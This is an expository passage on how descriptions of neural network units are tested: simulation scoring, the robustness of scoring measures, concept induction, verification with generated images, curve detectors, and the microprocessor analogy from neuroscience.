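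High scores can be unreliable too. Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text may contain no firings. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of top and random excerpts. *Open source automated interpretability*, a LessWrong post, gives an example of how simulation scoring can go wrong. In the example, a feature activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but its description is just "the word 'stop'".

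Suppose a unit activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but a description says it activates on every "stop". Suppose also that 10,000 tokens of ordinary text contain "stop" 20 times, five of them after "don't" or "won't". If the real and predicted activations are always 0 or 1, their correlation on this text is about 0.5. But in a test with the unit's five top excerpts and five random ones, every "stop" in the top excerpts follows "don't" or "won't", and the random excerpts probably contain no "stop". The overly broad description then scores 1.

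### Testing the best descriptions again

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences, to see whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired, and checked whether the description covered them.

The neurons fired on 64% of the cases that the descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the cases on which the neurons fired. These figures are the neurons' sensitivity and precision as detectors. The paper calls the 64% precision and the 50% recall, because it treats the description as the prediction and the firing as the truth. For example, a neuron described as detecting days of the week failed to fire on "Thursday" in one sentence.

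GPT-4's descriptions had an F1 score of 0.56, much better than the zero for random descriptions. The test counted any activation above zero as firing, so some of the errors may involve weak activations that later layers hardly use. But these were roughly the best 0.6% of all the descriptions, and even they were wrong about half the time when the neuron fired.

The second test used patching. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran such swaps on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, choosing groups of neurons in different ways. Except on the number tasks, neurons whose descriptions mentioned the right concept usually changed the answer no more often than randomly chosen neurons did.

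Choosing neurons by directly measuring whether they fired on the right tokens worked far better. In the first layer, the best-matching fifth of the neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. So the layer did contain neurons that mattered to these tasks, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron was enough to change the answer as predicted, and concluded that single neurons are probably the wrong thing to describe. That conclusion seems too strong, because a concept that several neurons carry in parallel will survive a change to any one of them, as happens in the redundant version of network A. Arora and colleagues later found a neuron in Llama that could by itself change the model's answer about state capitals, but they had selected it for its effect on the output.

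### Testing the scores themselves

If a score can be 1 for a wrong description, somebody needs to test the scores. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, did this for 18 measures from earlier studies and from statistics. Nearly all of them compare two lists: the unit's activation on each input, and a label for whether the input fits the description. The researchers started with correct labels and damaged them in two ways:

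- In the missing labels test, they removed half of the labels at random. This imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that fires on all cats.
- In the extra labels test, they added labels to random inputs until there were twice as many. This imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that fires only on dogs.

A usable measure should give the damaged labels a lower score. Suppose a unit fires on exactly the 40 inputs, out of 100,000, that contain a concept. The table gives the scores, with sensitivity and precision as defined earlier. AUC is the chance that an input on which the unit fires has a higher label than one on which it does not, counting ties as half.

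| Measure | Correct labels | Half missing | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.9996 |
| Sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9998 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy barely changes because it mostly counts the 99,960 inputs on which the unit does not fire. AUC has the same weakness in the extra labels test, since 40 false labels are a tiny share of so many inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this imbalance was the main reason measures failed, as most of the failing measures work for common concepts but not for rare ones. The same imbalance explains why a unit with 98% specificity was wrong in most of its firings.

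The researchers ran both tests on real units in image and language models and on simulated ones. A measure passed if its score dropped by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the units in every test. Only five measures passed: correlation, F1, IoU, cosine similarity (which resembles correlation but does not subtract the averages) and AUPRC (the area under a curve of precision against sensitivity). But correlation failed the extra labels test when the sample was half top examples and half random ones. This helps explain why the descriptions that Huang and colleagues tested scored so high and had so many errors.

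The most common human test, in which people look only at a unit's top examples and judge whether they fit the description, also fails because it measures only precision among those examples. The description "animal" would get a perfect score for a unit that detects only dogs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) finds that most existing evaluations of this kind have this problem, and instead collects human judgements that can be used to calculate a correlation.

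Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on units whose correct description they knew, such as the output unit for each class, because a measure can pass both tests and still be poor. They checked how reliably each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores close to 0. Correlation did best with 0.88, while F1 and IoU scored 0.81. Correlation on the mixed sample scored only 0.66. Cosine similarity came second, but it is risky because adding a constant to all of a unit's activations changes it a lot.

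### Concept induction

Concept induction covers every step from recording a unit's activations to running a statistical test on new images. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) applied it to a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, street and skyscraper. They examined the 64 units of a layer near the output.

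For each unit, they collected the photographs on which its activation was at least 80% of its maximum (the positive set) and those on which it was at most 20% (the negative set). People had already listed the objects in every photograph. The researchers linked these objects to a hierarchy of about two million concepts from Wikipedia. A reasoning program then looked for a concept, or a combination such as "mountain and bushes", that was true of the positive photographs and false of the negative ones. It ranked the candidates by

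coverage = (positives that fit + negatives that do not fit) / all photographs in both sets

For unit 1, the best candidate was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994. The researchers searched Google Images for crosswalks and found 233 pictures. They ran 80% of these through the network, and 88.7% of those activated the unit, compared with 28.9% of the pictures they had collected for other units' labels. A label counted as confirmed if at least 80% of its own pictures activated the unit.

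They kept the remaining 47 crosswalk pictures for a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the pictures by activation and checks whether those showing the concept rank higher than chance would explain. The median activation was 4.13 for crosswalks and 0 for other pictures, a difference far too large to be chance.

Searching for new pictures is essential because coverage is almost useless as evidence. For unit 60, the label "paper towels and jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the new pictures for that label activated the unit. Coverage is accuracy on the two sets, and accuracy fails both of the tests in the previous section. If few photographs strongly activate a unit, a label can get high coverage just by being absent from the many negative ones.

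The researchers also tested labels from CLIP-Dissect, which uses the image and text model CLIP to choose from 20,000 common English words, and from GPT-4, which received lists of the objects in the photographs. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler later repeated the procedure with another network and another collection of scenes, SUN2012, in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026).

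| Source of the labels | Confirmed units | Also passed the U test |
|---|---|---|
| Concept induction, first network | 20 of 64 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect, first network | 8 of 64 | 8 |
| GPT-4, first network | 27 of 64 | 25 |
| Concept induction, SUN2012 network | 32 of 64 | 29 |

Concept induction therefore found a label that passed both tests for 30% of the units in one network and 45% in the other. GPT-4 did better by this count, but many of its labels, such as "bathroom" and "living room", just repeat the classes the network was trained to recognise. Concept induction found more distinct labels, though six of the 32 confirmed units in the second network share the label "snowy mountain", which is also close to the name of a class.

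Confirmation is a weaker result than it sounds. The 2024 paper defines activating a unit as reaching 80% of its maximum, but its reported numbers suggest a much lower threshold, probably anything above zero. For the unit labelled "shower stall and cistern", 54% of the pictures that don't show the concept count as activating it, although their median activation is 0.32, compared with 5.34 for pictures that do.

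The 80% rule also ignores false alarms. The unit labelled "road" fired on every picture of a road and on 74% of the other pictures. A unit can pass the U test despite such false alarms, because the test only checks whether activations tend to be higher for the concept. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) sensibly proposes that each label come with an estimate of the unit's precision.

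*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) tests units against measured properties, such as texture and edges, instead of named objects. To pass, a pair of a unit and a property must show a difference on held-out farm images that is statistically significant and also large enough. Of 48,013 pairs, 27.4% passed. The average pass rate was 40.2% in middle layers and 12.0% in deep ones, perhaps because texture and edges are poor descriptions of what deep units detect.

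### Tests on generated images

One can generate pictures of a concept instead of searching for them. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) first drop units with no clear preference, which they identify by comparing a unit's strong activations with its median. For each remaining unit, they take the 20 images that activate it most, crop each to the part that activates the unit, group similar crops, and use CLIP to find the closest concepts for each group. An image generator then produces pictures of each concept. The activation rate is the share of these pictures on which the unit's activation is in the top 1% of its usual range.

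For one unit in a small image classifier, the method produced two candidate descriptions, "curly dense coat" and "small round whiskers". The activation rate was 98% for the first and 26% for the second, so the first was kept and the second rejected. The photographs that activated the unit most could not have shown which description was right, because the same dogs have both features.

In ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. Part of this gap arises because Ji and colleagues discard every concept that scores below the average and then average the rest. Without the verification step, the figure was 73%, which is still a clear improvement. The top 1% is a much stricter threshold than the one concept induction seems to have used, so the 86% is not comparable to the 80% that concept induction required for confirmation.

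However, generated pictures test only whether the unit fires on what the description names. If the curly coat unit also fired on woollen rugs, no number of generated pictures of dogs would reveal it. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that such tests are biased towards descriptions that are too narrow. They recommend combining generated inputs with labels on ordinary inputs, as Huang and colleagues did.

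### Curve detectors

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, made what is probably the most thorough case for any group of hidden units. They studied units in an early layer of Inception V1 that seemed to respond to curves, with each unit preferring a different orientation. Several kinds of evidence supported this:

- Examples: optimised pictures for these units showed curves. The photographs that activated them strongly nearly always contained a curve in the right orientation, and the researchers also examined weaker activations.
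- Synthetic curves: the units responded to plain drawn curves, without any of the fur, wheels or faces that accompany curves in photographs.
- Tuning by angle: when the researchers rotated a curve, the activation of one unit fell smoothly while that of the unit for the next orientation rose.
- Weights: each unit received positive weights from earlier units that detect lines and simpler curves, arranged along the shape of its preferred curve, and negative weights from those in conflicting orientations.
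- A hand-built replacement: in a follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), the researchers set the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand. These responded much like the originals, and putting them into the network restored some of the accuracy lost by removing the originals.

Agreement between these methods is strong evidence because they have different weaknesses. Drawings can separate a curve from what usually comes with it in photographs. Photographs are still needed to check that what activates the unit in drawings also matters in photographs. The weights are needed to explain why the unit responds as it does. The replacement is the most demanding test, because the weights the researchers wrote would lack anything important that they had misunderstood.

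In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer and tested their features with drawn curves in the same way. Some features matched the known units, and others responded to orientations for which there was no unit. The original descriptions of the units still held, but they did not cover every curve the layer could detect.

Few concepts allow such a study. Curves are easy to draw at every angle, and these units are close enough to the input for their weights to be interpretable. A concept like "Colorado" has no equivalent of angle to vary, and a neuron in the middle of a language model receives input from thousands of others, which makes its weights harder to interpret.

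### The microprocessor

A test result that fits a description is weaker evidence for it if the test would also have supported a false description. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording examined this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check the results. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

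Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in a chip in turn. Disabling nearly half of them made no difference, and disabling any one of nearly half stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, when disabled. Each transistor does a small part of some general operation, such as adding two numbers, and a game fails if it depends on that operation. So no transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, even if disabling it stops only that game. They also recorded how often each transistor switched and compared this with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Some transistors had neat tuning curves for brightness, although what they do has very little to do with brightness.

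Ablation would not have caught the first error, since it was the method that produced it. A significance test would not have helped either, because removing different transistors did stop different games, and the recordings did contain the tuning curves. A simulator given the description "switches more for bright pixels" could probably have scored well on further recordings of the same game.

New inputs would have been more useful. Calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" implies that every other program will run normally without it, but trying a few more programs would probably have turned up one that crashed. Such a test checks for false alarms, which the 80% rule in concept induction leaves out. The brightness claim could be tested fairly with the swap that Huang and colleagues used, by setting the transistor to the state it had when the screen was bright and checking whether the pixel gets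 brighter.

Trying to build a replacement by hand would have exposed both errors. The curve researchers could write weights for a curve detector because their description specified what the unit had to compute from its inputs. The labels "Donkey Kong" and "brightness" don't specify what a transistor computes, so anyone trying to replace it would have had to trace its connections and would have discovered the adder.
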